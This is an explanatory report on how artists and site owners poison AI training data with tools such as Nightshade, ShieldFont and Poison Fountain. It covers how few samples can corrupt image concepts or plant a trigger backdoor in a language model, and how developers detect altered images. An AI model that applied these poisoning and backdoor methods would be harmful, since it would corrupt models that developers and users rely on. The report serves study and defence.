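# Data poisoning by creators: when AI developers can detect it, and what late detection costs them

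## What is poisoned data, and how does it get from a creator's page into a model?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data, the examples a machine-learning model learns from, so that the trained model behaves wrongly. Computer scientists have studied it for years as a security problem, mostly in classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Generative AI models, which produce pictures, text or code on request, learn from enormous collections of material that developers copy from the public web, often without asking the people who made it. Some artists, writers and website owners have recently begun to fight back by poisoning that material. Creator poisoning means altering one's own published work or website so that a model trained on it without permission learns something wrong. A poison sample is one altered image, document or piece of code, and clean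 data is training data that nobody has altered to cause harm.

Poisoned pictures can get into a model because the datasets are so large. Those for the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 contain between 500 million and 5 billion pictures, according to *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the best-known poisoning tool for images. A person looking at one picture per second, day and night, would need about 158 years to view 5 billion. The people who assemble such datasets typically remove only pictures whose captions have too little detail or don't match the image.

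### How poisoning differs from other protections

The mildest protection is a file named robots.txt, in which a site owner can ask bots not to crawl the site. Search engines' bots used to consult this file (Posch, 2026, *ShieldFont*), but nothing compels a bot to comply. The Nightshade team called opt-out lists "unverifiable and unenforceable" (quoted in MediaNama, 2024), since an owner can rarely establish who ignored them. A server can also refuse a crawler outright, but Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, found that this sometimes backfires because it alerts the crawler's operator. Cloudflare's alternative leads unauthorised crawlers into a maze of realistic but irrelevant AI-written pages (Schneier on Security, 2025, *AI Data Poisoning*). Despite that article's title, the maze falls outside the definition above because its purpose is to waste the crawler's computing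 time, and any effect on a model is incidental.

Watermarking hides information in a work so that its owner can trace copies. *GlyphShield*, by Sun, Lu and colleagues, describes a common method for documents, which encodes the information in letter shapes that look almost identical to a reader. These marks are not meant to teach a model anything false.

Glaze is harder to separate from poisoning, because it comes from the same University of Chicago group as Nightshade and also makes small changes to an artist's pixels. It defends against an individual who fine-tunes an existing image model (trains it a little further) on 10 to 20 pictures by one artist to imitate that artist's style. Glaze assumes that most of those pictures are protected, and any damage stays in that person's copy of the model. Nightshade targets the base model that everybody uses, so a few poisoned samples have to work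 even when mixed with far more clean data. The detection problem for large developers therefore concerns Nightshade far more than Glaze.

Sans AI, a tool launched in December 2026, is a borderline case of data poisoning. It scrambles text so that people can read it but crawlers cannot. Bledsoe (2026), in *Sans AI is a font readable by humans but not by AI*, attributes it to the agency TBWA\Melbourne, RMIT University and the Australian Writers' Guild. When MacWright (2026), in *Sans AI*, tried the tool, the crawler's version came out as words spelled backwards, and MacWright called it "mostly marketing bluster". Even if the tool works as intended, it keeps a model from learning from the text, whereas poisoning teaches the model something wrong.

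### Three tools and what their makers want

An image generator first converts each training picture into a set of numbers, called features, that represent what the picture contains. Nightshade changes the pixels slightly, so that a picture captioned "dog" still looks like a dog to a person but has features resembling those of a cat. A model that trains on enough of these pairs of pictures and captions links the word "dog" to the wrong features and draws cats when users ask for dogs. This takes only a small number of pictures, because any one concept (a word such as "dog" or "cubism" that the model links to a kind of picture) makes up a small part of the dataset.

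In the statement that MediaNama quoted, the Nightshade team says its goal "is not to break models" but to make unlicensed data more expensive, until paying artists for a licence becomes the sensible choice. Ben Zhao, who leads the group, compared the tool to hot sauce in a lunch that somebody keeps stealing from the office fridge, according to The Week's *Nightshade*, which also reported a quarter of a million downloads in five days. Shawn Shan, the paper's lead author, conceded in Keegan's interview *Meet Nightshade* that the tool can do nothing about pictures that developers have already collected.

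Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, targets language models without changing the website owner's own writing. Owners hide links on their pages, and crawlers that follow the links reach a practically endless supply of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. Futurism, citing The Register, reports that the organisers work for major US AI companies. Their website describes machine intelligence as a threat to the human species, and their stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" rather than to obtain licensing deals. One of them told The Register that regulation could no longer stop a technology already spread around the world, and that only weapons remained.

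ShieldFont is a free web font from the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype. Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* dates its launch to October 2025, and technology outlets were covering it by August 2026. It exploits the difference between a web page's source code, which most mass crawlers copy, and the page a browser displays. The source code contains decoy words, which the font displays as the real ones. For example, where a reader sees a knight riding his horse into battle, the crawler saves a knight riding his engine. ShieldFont replaces about a quarter of the meaningful words, always with words of the same grammatical type, as TechSpot explains, because developers' filters discard obvious nonsense. The result can still be awkward, as in the phrase "why I beefed microwaving that" from the crawler's version of ShieldFont's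 *Live demo*.

The studio's founders reject the label "anti-AI" and told Creative Bloq, for *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI*, that they object only to the idea that "publishing is the same as consenting". In their white paper, quoted in Ars Technica's *The web's newest weapon against AI scrapers is a font* (2026), they offer publishers "a practical opt-out from unauthorized AI training" and promise to disrupt the collected text if a developer ignores that choice. But in the project's documentation, as Fstoppers reports, they write, "we do not claim it damages the model that trains on it".

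These aims determine whether poisoning still succeeds when a developer detects it. Shan told Keegan that if companies filter out Nightshade images, "we also win", because the pictures then stay out of training, which is what the artists asked for. A writer also succeeds if a developer discards their shielded page. Poison Fountain, however, fails if a developer finds and deletes its faulty code.

### From the page to the product

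A poisoned sample affects a model only if it gets through a series of steps, and a developer can examine different things at each one.

**Crawling.** A crawler is a program that follows links and saves what it finds. For a picture, it saves the file and its alt text, a short description that browsers show when the picture fails to load. The alt text later serves as the caption. At this stage the developer can inspect provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and who could have changed it. This record includes the address, the date, and whether the site had asked crawlers to stay away. The developer can also render a page as a browser would and compare the result with the source code. Ordinary text-recognition software can recover the real words from a screenshot of a shielded page, though this takes more computation per page than copying the code.

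**Curation.** Next the developer extracts the useful content, removes duplicates and filters the rest. For pictures, an automated model scores how well each caption fits. Crude poison, such as an unaltered photograph of a cat captioned "dog", is easy to catch at this point, which is why Shan and colleagues built Nightshade. For text, developers use quality filters and sometimes perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a passage and tends to expose gibberish. Curation is the last point at which developers can inspect, score and delete individual samples before training blends them all into one set of numerical settings.

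Before a full-scale training run, developers do trial runs with small models to test data and settings. They can train one model with material from a doubtful source and one without, then compare the two. This comparison measures the effect of a whole batch, so a single bad page will normally go unnoticed.

**Pretraining** is the long, costly first stage of training, on very large amounts of data, and it makes up most of the final run for a model meant for release. Engineers watch the loss, a running measure of the model's errors, and save checkpoints, copies of the model from which training can resume. They can test each checkpoint as they would a finished model. Developers of image generators often continue training an earlier model instead of starting from scratch. Shan and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were each trained this way. Poison can therefore enter a model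 that was clean when first released, though the developer then has the older version for comparison.

**Post-training** turns the pretrained model into a product through shorter stages, such as training on example answers or on people's ratings of its output. These datasets are far smaller than those used in pretraining, so staff can read a larger share of them. Staff can also question the model directly and look for odd behaviour. But post-training may hide a fault from pretraining without removing it.

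After a model is released, the developer can study complaints and usage records, and outsiders can run their own tests. Tracing a complaint back to a particular website requires records of where the data came from, kept from the crawl onwards. Meanwhile, other companies may already be building on the model. NovelAI and Scenario.gg, for instance, train public image models further on their own data, which passes on existing faults and gives new poisoned data another way to enter.

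### Three kinds of damage

Where in this sequence a developer has a real chance of noticing something depends on what the poison does.

Nightshade in its basic form corrupts one concept for everyone who uses the model. If that concept is "dog", prompts such as "a large dog driving a car" and "a dog running in snow" produce cats, with no special phrase needed. Anyone who asks for a dog will see the fault at once, but a tester who tries a few hundred popular words may miss the affected one. The captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a commonly used public dataset of 600 million pictures, contain 22,833 different English words. The damage also spreads to related concepts. In Shan and colleagues' experiments, poison against "fantasy art" also distorted "dragon" and the style of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan. This spillover stops users from avoiding the fault by rewording a request, but it also gives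 testers more chances to find it.

A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a trigger sets off, is much harder to find. The trigger is a phrase or pattern, and without it the model acts normally. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a few pixels in a corner that make the model misread the rest of the picture. Tests that don't include the trigger won't reveal the backdoor, so good scores are only weak evidence that a model doesn't have one. Neither Nightshade nor ShieldFont plants backdoors, and nothing in the accounts of Poison Fountain suggests that it does, but a website owner who controls what a crawler reads could still try to plant one.

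Poisoning can also lower a model's general quality. Shan and colleagues found that many separate Nightshade attacks on one model, 250 in the case of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, damaged its handling of basic visual features until it could no longer produce meaningful pictures. Poison Fountain's buggy code could similarly make a model slightly worse at programming overall. Engineers would notice a collapse, but they may never suspect poison as the cause of a slight decline, because poor settings or ordinary bad data can produce the same dip in test scores.

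### Measuring a detector, and counting what is lost

Claims that a method "detects" poison mean little without three numbers. Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the method catches. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned.

When poison is rare, a detector can have high recall and a low false positive rate but still have poor precision. Suppose a collection of one million pictures contains 100 poison samples, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 of the poison samples but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean pictures, so its precision is just under 1%. The developer must either discard about 111 good pictures for each bad one or pay people to check the flagged pictures. With 5 billion pictures, the same false positive rate would produce about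 50 million wrong flags. The 10% of poison samples that the detector misses may still be enough to damage the model.

Developers pay to train on any poisoned data their detector misses. The money, power and work already spent on training are sunk costs, which no later decision can recover. Shan and colleagues cite a figure of 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about $600,000, for the first version of Stable Diffusion. If its developers had discovered serious contamination just after training ended, they could not have recovered that sum by releasing the model, trying to repair it or throwing it away. They could only have decided whether to spend more. With a checkpoint from before the poison entered, they could have resumed training from there and lost only the training that came after it.

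## How much poisoned data does it take to damage a model?

A developer's chance of finding poisoned data before paying to train on it depends largely on the amount. If damage required one bad picture in five, anyone who looked through a few dozen samples would notice, but if a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions are enough, nobody will find them by reading.

Recent experiments suggest that the amount of poisoned data needed to damage a model depends on what the poison is supposed to do, so no single percentage applies. Until 2023, researchers usually gave the amount as a share of the training set. For classifiers, Shan and colleagues put the accepted figures at 5% for a backdoor and 20% for an attack that lowers overall accuracy, and one earlier backdoor for an image generator needed half the dataset. Large models therefore looked safe, because even 1% of a web-scale image dataset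 is millions of pictures, far more than a group of artists could supply.

### Corrupting one concept

"Nightshade" first challenged earlier estimates of the percentage of training data that must be poisoned to damage a model in 2023, and a security conference published the paper the following year. The image generators tested are now several generations old, but the paper's reasoning still applies.

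Shan and colleagues start from what they call concept sparsity, meaning that any one concept appears in only a small share of the training data. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned pictures, the word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of captions, or roughly 600,000. "Fantasy" appears in 0.04%, and more than 92% of all nouns are rarer than that. Somebody who wants to change what a model draws for "dog" therefore mainly has to outweigh the dog pictures, not the other 599 million. Pictures of puppies and wolves also affect what a model learns about dogs, so Shan and colleagues counted captions with related meanings as well. This raised some figures a great deal ("portrait" went from 0.17% to 3.28%) and others barely ("alien" went from 0.0087% to 0.012%). Even by this count, over 92% of concepts were each linked to less than 0.2% of the pictures.

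The team then attacked 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles) in four models. It trained one model from scratch on a million captioned pictures. It took three existing models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, and trained them further on 100,000 new clean pictures with poison mixed in. An attack succeeded if the model drew something else when asked for the concept. An automated classifier and 185 volunteers judged the results.

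Plain mislabelling, such as giving cat photographs dog captions, took 500 to 1,000 samples to work. In the model trained from scratch, 500 samples succeeded 77% of the time according to the classifier and 82% according to the volunteers, and 1,000 samples raised these rates to 92% and 98%. The three finished models were somewhat more resistant. The effect on SDXL was weak at 500 samples, but across the three models, 750 samples succeeded about 85% of the time and 1,000 samples succeeded more than 90% of the time.

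Nightshade's optimisation reduced the number of poisoned samples needed to about 100, and attacks with 50 succeeded 70 to 80% of the time. Ordinary dog photographs differ in pose, background and caption, so their effects on the model partly cancel out, whereas Nightshade's samples all change the model in the same way. Optimisation works best when the person making the poison has the same model as the developer. When the two models differed, attacks with 200 samples succeeded 72 to 90% of the time, depending on the pair.

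If "dog" appears in 0.1% of captions, an update of 100,000 pictures contains about 100 clean pictures labelled "dog", so the 100 poisoned pictures roughly matched them in number. The result shows that a short update is easy to corrupt, but 100 poisoned pictures might not be enough in a training run on 600 million.

Shan and colleagues found that the number of poison samples needed rose in direct proportion to the number of clean pictures related to a concept, and averaged 2% of that number. They tested this only in the model they trained from scratch. The following table applies the 2% figure to LAION-Aesthetic. The shares are the team's measurements, and the other figures are calculated from them, assuming that a rule found with about a million pictures also holds for 600 million.

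| Concept | Share of pictures with related captions | Related clean pictures | Poison samples needed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 394,000 |
| night | 1.69% | 10.1 million | 203,000 |
| dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| anime | 0.036% | 216,000 | 4,300 |
| alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,400 |

A coordinated group of artists could produce a few thousand pictures, but its members would have to choose the same concept, and crawlers would have to collect enough of the results. The team expects that developers will never collect a large portion of the released poison samples. Producing several hundred thousand pictures to poison "portrait" would be much harder.

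More poisoned samples also do more damage to related concepts. When the number of samples targeting one concept in SDXL rose from 100 to 300, the failure rate for moderately related concepts rose from 69% to 88%. Unrelated concepts failed about 5% of the time in both cases, which is within the normal error rate of a clean model.

### Wrecking an image generator as a whole

To damage the whole model, the team poisoned many randomly chosen concepts with 100 samples each. It measured the damage with FID, a standard score for how far the features of generated pictures differ from those of real ones. Lower is better, and random noise scores 49.4. The percentages in brackets are the poisoned share of the training mix, calculated from the team's sample counts.

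| Concepts poisoned | FID of SDXL after the update | FID of the model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 28.5 (9%) | 22.5 (1%) |
| 250 | 39.6 (20%) | 29.3 (2.4%) |
| 500 | 47.4 (33%) | 36.1 (5%) |
| 1,000 | no score given | 44.2 (9%) |

With 250 concepts poisoned, SDXL scored worse than a generator from 2017 (FID 35.5), but this took 25,000 poison samples alongside 100,000 clean ones, or one picture in five. (The paper's appendix gives the number of clean pictures as 50,000, which would make it one in three.) With 500 to 1,000 concepts poisoned, SDXL's pictures looked like random noise. The model trained from scratch, which had no earlier clean training, deteriorated at smaller shares of poison, but it still took about 5% to make it score worse than the 2017 generator. So although a small number of pictures can corrupt one concept, ruining the whole model took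 percentages similar to the old ones. In a dataset of 600 million pictures, 5% would be 30 million.

### Planting a trigger in a language model

The most widely reported number in this field comes from a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) examined whether planting a trigger becomes harder as models and their datasets grow.

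The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training). The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which earlier research had found to be a good use of computing power. At that ratio, the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison samples through each dataset. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

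Each poison sample began as an ordinary document and turned into random tokens after a trigger phrase, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The team tested this by having each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the results. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly broken.

With 250 poison samples, models of every size learned the behaviour, and perplexity after the trigger had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 samples. Models of all sizes picked up the behaviour after a similar number of poison samples. The 250 samples contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

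In further experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. In fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the same language switch after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. According to formulas the team fitted to its fine-tuning results, a dataset 100 times larger needs only three to five more poisoned examples.

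The number 250 generalises less well than the pattern. A model processes its training data in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one. When the researchers put more poisoned samples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total, perhaps because it has to make a certain number of separate adjustments before it learns the behaviour. In one test with entirely poisoned batches, Pythia needed about four batches of 1,024 samples, or some 4,100. Pages that a crawler collects from the open web would probably be scattered through the data, so the lower figure is more likely to apply to them. But gibberish is easy to teach, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more samples. They also did not show that a trigger planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training.

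The poisoned models otherwise worked normally. On eight standard tests of language and reasoning, a Pythia model with the German trigger scored within one percentage point of the clean version, and on some tests it scored slightly higher.

### Lowering a language model's general quality

A creator who wants to make a language model worse for everybody needs to know how far its ordinary performance falls as the poisoned share of its training data rises. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) reports experiments on models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, trained on ordinary web text. For each poisoned model, the researchers trained a clean one with the same design and schedule, then measured the perplexity of both on clean text. Their poison resembled that of Souly and colleagues, with a trigger followed by gibberish or, in a second version,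 by French, but they used more of it and tested the models without the trigger.

They define the damage, Δ, as

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

so a Δ of 0.05 means that perplexity is 5% higher than it would have been. The results roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, C sets the scale of the damage, and the exponent a describes how sharply the damage responds to ε. If a developer removes nine tenths of the poison, the damage falls to a tenth of its original level when a is 1, to a hundredth when a is 2, and only to about a third when a is 0.5.

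Standard theory predicts an exponent of 2. Training resembles a search for the lowest point of a bowl, where each position is a possible setting of the parameters and the height is the model's error on clean text. When a fraction ε of the data is poisoned, training instead minimises (1 − ε) times the clean error plus ε times the error on the poison. If both errors vary smoothly and ε is small, this moves the lowest point sideways by a distance proportional to ε. Near the bottom of the original bowl, the height rises with the square of the distance from the lowest point, so the damage is proportional to ε².

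Poisoning moves the parameters by −εH⁻¹g. Here g is the difference between the slopes of the poison error and the clean error, and H is the curvature of the clean training error, both taken at the clean training error's minimum. The damage is ½ε²gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g, where G is the curvature of the error on the test text. Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth theory of this kind cannot produce a fractional exponent.

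If the exponent were 2, small shares of poison would do almost no harm. The measured exponents were generally not whole numbers, and they changed during training. They started near 1, then fell in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones, towards a value that the theory places between 1 and 2. At the end of the planned training, larger models had both a higher exponent and a higher C. A higher exponent reduces the damage from small shares of poison, but a higher C increases the damage from any share. The experiments therefore don't support a simple claim that large models are safer or more fragile.

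Halder and colleagues trace the fractional exponents to rare material. Some of what a model could learn comes from examples so uncommon that training stops before the model has fully absorbed them. In terms of the bowl, some directions are nearly level. The model is still moving along them when training ends, and a little poison can push it a long way. When the clean error that remains shrinks with training time at a rate β and the influence of the poison grows at a rate γ, the theory gives

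a = 2β / (β + γ)

With β = 1 and γ = ½, for example, a is 4/3. If the clean error vanishes very quickly, β is large and a returns to 2. The researchers proved that rare data can produce fractional exponents in a simplified mathematical model. Extending this result to language models requires assumptions that they leave for later work to establish, including one about how long training lasts relative to the amount of poison.

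Their simplified model also shows an effect similar to concept sparsity. When each feature of the data has only a few clean examples, a single poison sample can take over that feature, so adding poison ruins more features. When each feature has many clean examples, the damage depends on how much they dilute the poison. In one worked case, the exponent is 0.5 with few clean examples per feature and 1 with many. The model is more fragile with few, because the damage shrinks more slowly as poison becomes scarce.

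The experiments provide limited evidence about poisoning by creators, for two reasons. First, the law may not hold at very small shares, so it isn't a reliable way to estimate the general damage from 0.00016% poison. Second, the poison carried a trigger, so a model could learn to produce gibberish only for prompts that contain it. Faulty code without a trigger, such as Poison Fountain's, may do more general damage at the same share.

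### Why some poison works by count and some by ratio

Nightshade needed more poisoned samples as the clean data grew, because the training set contained clean examples that contradicted the poison. Planting a trigger in a language model did not take more samples as the clean data grew, because no clean examples contradicted the trigger.

If a dataset contains 600,000 ordinary dog pictures, the poison has to outweigh their influence to change what the model draws when asked for a dog. An invented trigger phrase, however, doesn't occur in clean text. Adding a billion clean documents therefore makes the poison a smaller percentage of the total without showing the model a different way to continue after the phrase. Further clean training can still gradually weaken the trigger.

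Souly and colleagues mention another possible reason, that larger models learn from fewer examples and so might make up for the dilution. This probably contributes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because at each of two fixed sizes, 600 million and 2 billion parameters, their models responded to the trigger in much the same way when the amount of clean text varied fourfold.

The claim that 250 documents can "poison" a model of any size is easy to misread. In the experiment, the documents created a hidden weakness that a specific phrase sets off, and the model worked normally for everyone who didn't type that phrase. Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI*, describes this weakness correctly but ends by remarking that sometimes "all it takes is a few bad inputs to spoil the entire output", which is a different kind of damage. The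 article also refers to the largest models on the market, whereas the largest in the experiment had 13 billion parameters.

Poisoning 1% of the same model's training text would take 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Poisoning 1% of a training run on 10 trillion tokens would take around 60 million such documents. If the pattern for triggers holds at that scale, which nobody has shown, a few hundred documents would still be enough to plant a trigger.

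The effect of the tools that creators actually use depends mostly on the ratio of poisoned to clean data. When ShieldFont replaces "horse" with "engine", the altered sentence is far outnumbered by normal sentences about horses on the web. Poison Fountain's buggy code is likewise mixed in with a vast amount of working code. Neither should affect a large model much unless it makes up a noticeable share of the training data on its subject.

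Rare subjects are the exception because damaging them should take very few poisoned samples. The name of a little-known illustrator, a character from a small comic or a programming library with few users may appear in only a few hundred clean samples, and 2% of a few hundred is fewer than ten. The 2% rule must stop working below some minimum, since a pattern has to appear in the training data a certain number of times before a model learns it, but the number required should still be small. Shan and colleagues similarly suggested that Disney might poison its pictures of Cinderella. Creators thus have the most power over subjects for which they supply almost all the material. The damage would be narrow, since the developer would mainly lose the ability to imitate that one artist or character, but this is what many artists want.

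### What the quantity means for detection

Suppose the 13-billion-parameter model's training text consisted of 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the developer had a detector that caught every poisoned document and wrongly flagged only one clean document in 10,000. If the data contained 250 documents with a trigger, the detector would flag all of them along with about 26,000 clean ones, so just under 1% of the flagged documents would be poisoned. If an attacker had instead poisoned 1% of the documents to lower the model's general quality, about 99% of the flagged documents would be poisoned. An attack that needs a large share of the data therefore gives the developer far more poisoned documents to find. It also tends to leave other signs, such as thousands of similar pages from the same group of websites.

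A detector that misses some samples can still be useful. When the damage depends on the proportion of poisoned data, each sample removed reduces the damage, at a rate that depends on the exponent. To stop a trigger from working, the developer has to get the number of poisoned documents below a threshold, which was between 100 and 250 in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Removing 150 of 250 would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. But an attacker who expects a filter to catch 60% of the poison can publish 1,000 documents, and 400 would get through.

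Catching nearly all the poisoned data matters most when its effect is also hard to see in the finished model. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the researchers behind the 250-document result, told Nolan that developers can fairly easily spot a model that stops responding. He was more worried about a model that becomes less helpful only to certain groups of people, in response to particular words or patterns in their requests.

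## Can poisoned images be found before training?

A developer who builds a detector for Nightshade can find nearly all the pictures that the tool has altered. In the Nightshade team's tests, the best general-purpose filter caught only about half of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged one clean picture in ten. But a detector built for one tool has to learn from examples of that tool's output, so it can miss kinds of alteration that those examples don't include.

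### Why an altered picture passes a caption check

The program that turns a picture into features, called an encoder, reacts strongly to some pixel changes that people hardly see. To find such a change, Nightshade starts with an ordinary picture of a dog, x, and has an image generator draw a typical cat, a. It then searches for the change to the dog's pixels, δ, that minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖²

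F is the encoder, so the formula measures the distance between the features of the altered dog image and those of the cat image. The search must also keep the visible difference between x and x + δ below a fixed limit. Shan and colleagues measure this difference with a score designed to match people's judgements of how similar two pictures look. The tool can therefore change many pixels, as long as people would barely notice.

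Developers usually check pictures against their captions using an alignment model, a program that has learned to match pictures with text. The model computes its own features for the picture and the caption, then scores how well they fit. A Nightshade picture captioned "dog" usually gets a normal score because it does show a dog and the alteration was aimed at a different encoder.

Shan and colleagues think the two encoders respond differently because they learned different tasks. An alignment model matches pictures with text, which mainly requires capturing the overall content. An image generator's encoder has to keep enough detail to rebuild the picture, so fine changes affect it more.

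### The Nightshade team's own tests

Shan and colleagues tested five defences, generally with 300 poison samples for each concept they attacked. They had also designed the attack, so they had less reason than its opponents to search hard for a filter that beats it. Their results are best read as evidence about the filters developers already had in 2023.

**High loss.** The first defence uses a model already trained on clean data to find and remove the image-caption pairs with the highest loss. Poisoned pairs should have high loss because the image's features don't match the caption. When the filter wrongly flagged 10% of clean samples, it caught 47% of the poisoned ones. At that rate it would miss about 159 of 300 poison samples, more than the roughly 100 that Nightshade needed to corrupt a concept in a short update. Removing the flagged samples reduced the attack's success rate by less than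 5%.

The filter performs poorly because many clean web pictures have odd captions or unusual content, and these also produce a high loss. Deleting them removes unusual pictures that help a model learn to draw unusual things.

The team also reported a precision of 73% for this filter. With a recall of 47% and a false positive rate of 10%, precision can only be that high if more than a third of the tested samples are poisoned, which is a far larger share than in any web dataset.

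An alignment model, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, caught 89% of crudely mislabelled pictures at a false positive rate of 10%. At the same rate, it caught only 47% of pictures altered by Nightshade. Flagging pictures at random would have caught 10%, so the alteration does affect the model's scores, but too little to be of much use for detection. Shan and colleagues acknowledged that a developer might do better with an alignment model adapted to this purpose, and left that for later research.

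**Concept frequency.** Poisoning "dog" means adding pictures with dog captions, so a developer could look for concepts that suddenly become more common. But frequencies also vary by chance and with the news. When the team repeatedly drew two random samples of 500,000 pictures from LAION-5B, a public dataset of about 5 billion, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30%. Adding 300 poison samples to the data for the model trained from scratch changed the frequency of over 91% of the attacked concepts by less than 30%.

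In a very large dataset, the signal would be even weaker. If poison equal to about 2% of a concept's clean pictures is enough, as the team's experiments suggest, a successful attack raises the concept's frequency by only about 2%. Even a developer who noticed the increase could trace it only to a concept, not to the individual pictures responsible.

**Automatic recaptioning.** A developer can replace every caption from the web with one written by a captioning model. This corrects crude mislabelling, because the model will caption a photograph of a cat "cat". However, it will usually caption a Nightshade picture of a dog "dog" or something related, which restores the pairing that the attack needs. Recaptioning lowered the attack's success rate by less than 6%.

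**Gradient outliers.** A sample's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's parameters. Poison might change the parameters in an unusual direction, but a search for such outliers detected fewer than 32% of the poison samples. Calculating a gradient also takes most of the computation needed to train on the sample, so a developer would have to use a smaller model for the check to save much computation.

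### Captioning models can be fooled too

Recaptioning has become more important since these tests. According to *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), developers now pair training pictures with detailed captions from vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. Wu and colleagues, from the same Chicago group as the Nightshade team, altered pictures so that these models would describe them wrongly. Their attacks succeeded more than 73% of the time against commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft, without access to the services' inner workings.

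In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) divided each picture into 577 patches and changed seven of them, about 1.2%. Captioning models then produced the attacker's chosen caption 94 to 96% of the time. The attack is universal, so the attacker doesn't have to design a new alteration for each picture.

A successful attack of this kind makes the developer write the false caption. A separate alignment model may catch the mismatch, as it caught 89% of the mislabelled pictures in the Nightshade tests. But Wu and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get around it, and they expect this contest to lower the quality of training data and raise the cost of developing image generators. Recaptioning therefore cannot replace a search for altered pixels.

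### A detector that learns from the tool's output

None of the five defences involved training a detector on Nightshade pictures, although anyone who downloads the tool can make as many as they like. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) ran pictures through publicly available protection tools, including Nightshade, and trained a model to recognise the alterations. They presented it in August 2025, nearly two years after the Nightshade paper first appeared.

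LightShed is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version. Most autoencoders learn to reproduce the whole picture. This one learns to discard the subject of the picture and reproduce only the alteration. The process has three steps, which Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe as follows:

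1. LightShed takes a picture and reconstructs the alteration that it appears to contain.
2. It calculates the Shannon entropy of that reconstruction and flags the picture if the entropy is above a threshold of about 0.07.
3. To clean a flagged picture, it subtracts the reconstruction from it.

Shannon entropy measures how varied a set of values is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the reconstruction that has the value i. A blank reconstruction has a single value throughout, so its entropy is zero. When LightShed recognises no alteration, its output is nearly blank and the entropy stays below the threshold. An alteration it recognises appears in the output as a visible pattern, which raises the entropy.

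Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of images altered with Nightshade and flagged none of the clean ones. They also demonstrated it on Glaze and other protections, and found that a single model could recognise several kinds of alteration. Their code is available only on request and for research, according to the LightShed website, but a large developer could build its own version from the published method.

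### Why the alterations are recognisable

Martin and colleagues examined what LightShed detects by comparing its internal features for four versions of each of nine pictures: the original, one altered by Glaze, one altered by Nightshade, and one altered by Nightshade and then Glaze. The four versions of each picture clustered together, but within each cluster the Nightshade version was separate from the original. The middle layers of LightShed's encoder reacted most strongly to the alterations.

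The researchers also used Fourier analysis, which breaks a picture into patterns of different fineness and direction. Random noise spreads over all directions, but Glaze and Nightshade mostly changed pictures along directions that were already prominent, such as those of edges and shading. This helps hide the changes from people but also makes them regular enough for a model to learn. Some regularity may be hard to avoid, because an alteration has to shift features consistently to be effective.

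The same study gives much lower detection rates than Foerster and colleagues do.

| Alteration | Average entropy of the reconstruction | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Nightshade | 1.271 | 93.8% |
| Glaze | 0.908 | 50.0% |
| Nightshade, then Glaze | 2.460 | 100% |
| Random noise | 2.418 | 77.1% |
| Random noise, enlarged fourfold | 0.002 | 0% |

The percentages in the table probably describe test combinations of noise and masks, not pictures as artists would publish them. Martin and colleagues combined six kinds of noise with six masks, which cover or weaken parts of the noise, at eight levels of strength. That makes 288 combinations, or 48 for each kind of noise, and the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 48. The rate for Nightshade, for example, would be 45 out of 48. The missed cases may therefore be alterations so faint or patchy that they would do little harm in training.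 LightShed detected 31% of combinations at the lowest strength and 72% at medium strength.

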